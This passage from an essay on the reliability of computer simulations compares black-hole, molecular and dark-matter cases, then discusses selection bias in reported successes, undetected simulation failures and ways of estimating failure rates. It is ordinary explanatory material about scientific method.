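|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Chosen by the users | Einstein's, untested in such strong gravity | Schrödinger's, well tested | Newton's, with assumptions about dark matter |
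| Check on the calculation | Constant energy, and an exact case without the important term | Weak in the first program, good in the second | A guarantee for the energy but not the shape | The usual convergence test, passed |
| Agreement between methods | Three kinds of spring in one study | Very different programs | An earlier, simpler calculation | Many simulations, all with softened particles |
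| Earlier success | None | Decades of failure | Some, with other small molecules | Long and good |
| Outcome | Right for the times simulated | Confirmed | Confirmed | Most disruption artificial |

A track record would have been a poor guide. By 2005, programs for simulating merging black holes had mostly broken down, and people who went by that record would have doubted the result that turned out to be right. Dark-matter simulations had a long record of success, and astronomers routinely used them to interpret how galaxies cluster. But success with large structures was little evidence that the simulations were right about whether a small clump survives.

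Good equations don't distinguish the reliable simulations from the unreliable ones either, since nobody blames Newton's law for the vanishing clumps. Convergence tests are a slightly worse guide, because the clump result passed its tests while the first black-hole simulation had only uneven results.

Agreement between methods seems to separate the four cases better, if we consider what the methods had in common. The second black-hole program replaced the parts of the first that were most likely to be wrong. The dark-matter simulations differed in many ways but all used softened particles, which were the problem. Theory helped most when people used it to work out what a particular error would do, as with the energy of the kicks. Four cases are far too few to prove any of this, but they fit the earlier argument that models are independent only if they go wrong for different reasons.

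The string simulation mainly had to solve its equations correctly, because it served as a counterexample to a general expectation. The other three simulations were about real things, so their equations also had to describe those things correctly.

### The failures that nobody notices

Three successes out of four are weak evidence that such simulations are reliable, because people choose cases like these after learning whether the simulation was right. Suppose scientists run 1,000 simulations of untested conditions and half are right. Evidence later turns up for 100 of them, and again half are right. Writers then retell 20 of the 50 successes but only 2 of the 50 failures, because correct predictions make better stories. A reader who knows only those stories will count 20 successes in 22 and think that such simulations are right 91% of the time.

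Even the 100 would not be a fair sample in practice. Evidence usually comes first from conditions close to ones already measured, and simulations are more likely to be right under those conditions. LIGO detected merging black holes ten years after the first successful simulation of a merger, but nobody will be able to check a simulation of buried nuclear waste that soon.

Many failures are never discovered. Imbert compares simulating with juggling. Jugglers know at once whether they have succeeded, but a simulation that has gone wrong usually still produces numbers, which may look reasonable. The old black-hole programs were unusual because they crashed, so everyone could see that they had failed, whereas the dark-matter programs ran smoothly to the end.

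Other scientists may not find the mistake either. Imbert points out that they often can't see the details of a computation, that repeating it is difficult, and that exposing someone else's error takes time and brings little reward. If the result looks suspicious, they may ignore it. Counting published corrections would therefore greatly underestimate how often simulations fail.

Many simulations depend on random number generators. Imbert cites a 2007 study which found that 40 of the 58 generators in a popular scientific library had defects in the way they started up. A small defect may not affect a given result, so most of the simulations that used these generators weren't necessarily wrong. But users would have seen no sign of the defects in the output.

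Imbert suggests estimating the failure rate indirectly, as researchers have done with courts. Researchers usually can't know whether a verdict was correct, but if two juries reach opposite verdicts in the same case, one of them must be wrong. Likewise, if two teams simulate the same model and get different answers, at least one has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right answer. The method is useful in untested conditions because it needs no observations. However, it gives only a minimum failure rate, because teams that make the same mistake will agree.

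Attempts to repeat published work give a rough idea of the difficulty. In a study that Imbert describes, two researchers tried to repeat the computing research in 601 papers and classed 47% of it as not repeatable. A result that nobody can repeat may still be correct. These were also papers in computer science, not simulations of nature, but computer scientists are unlikely to be more careless with programs than other scientists.

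A fairer record would include every prediction, written down before the evidence arrives. Chemists do this in blind tests of crystal structures, where an organiser withholds the measured structure until all the teams have sent in their calculations. The failures then count as much as the successes. But someone must already have measured the structure, so these tests can only show how well simulations do in conditions that have been tested, even if the teams haven't seen the results.
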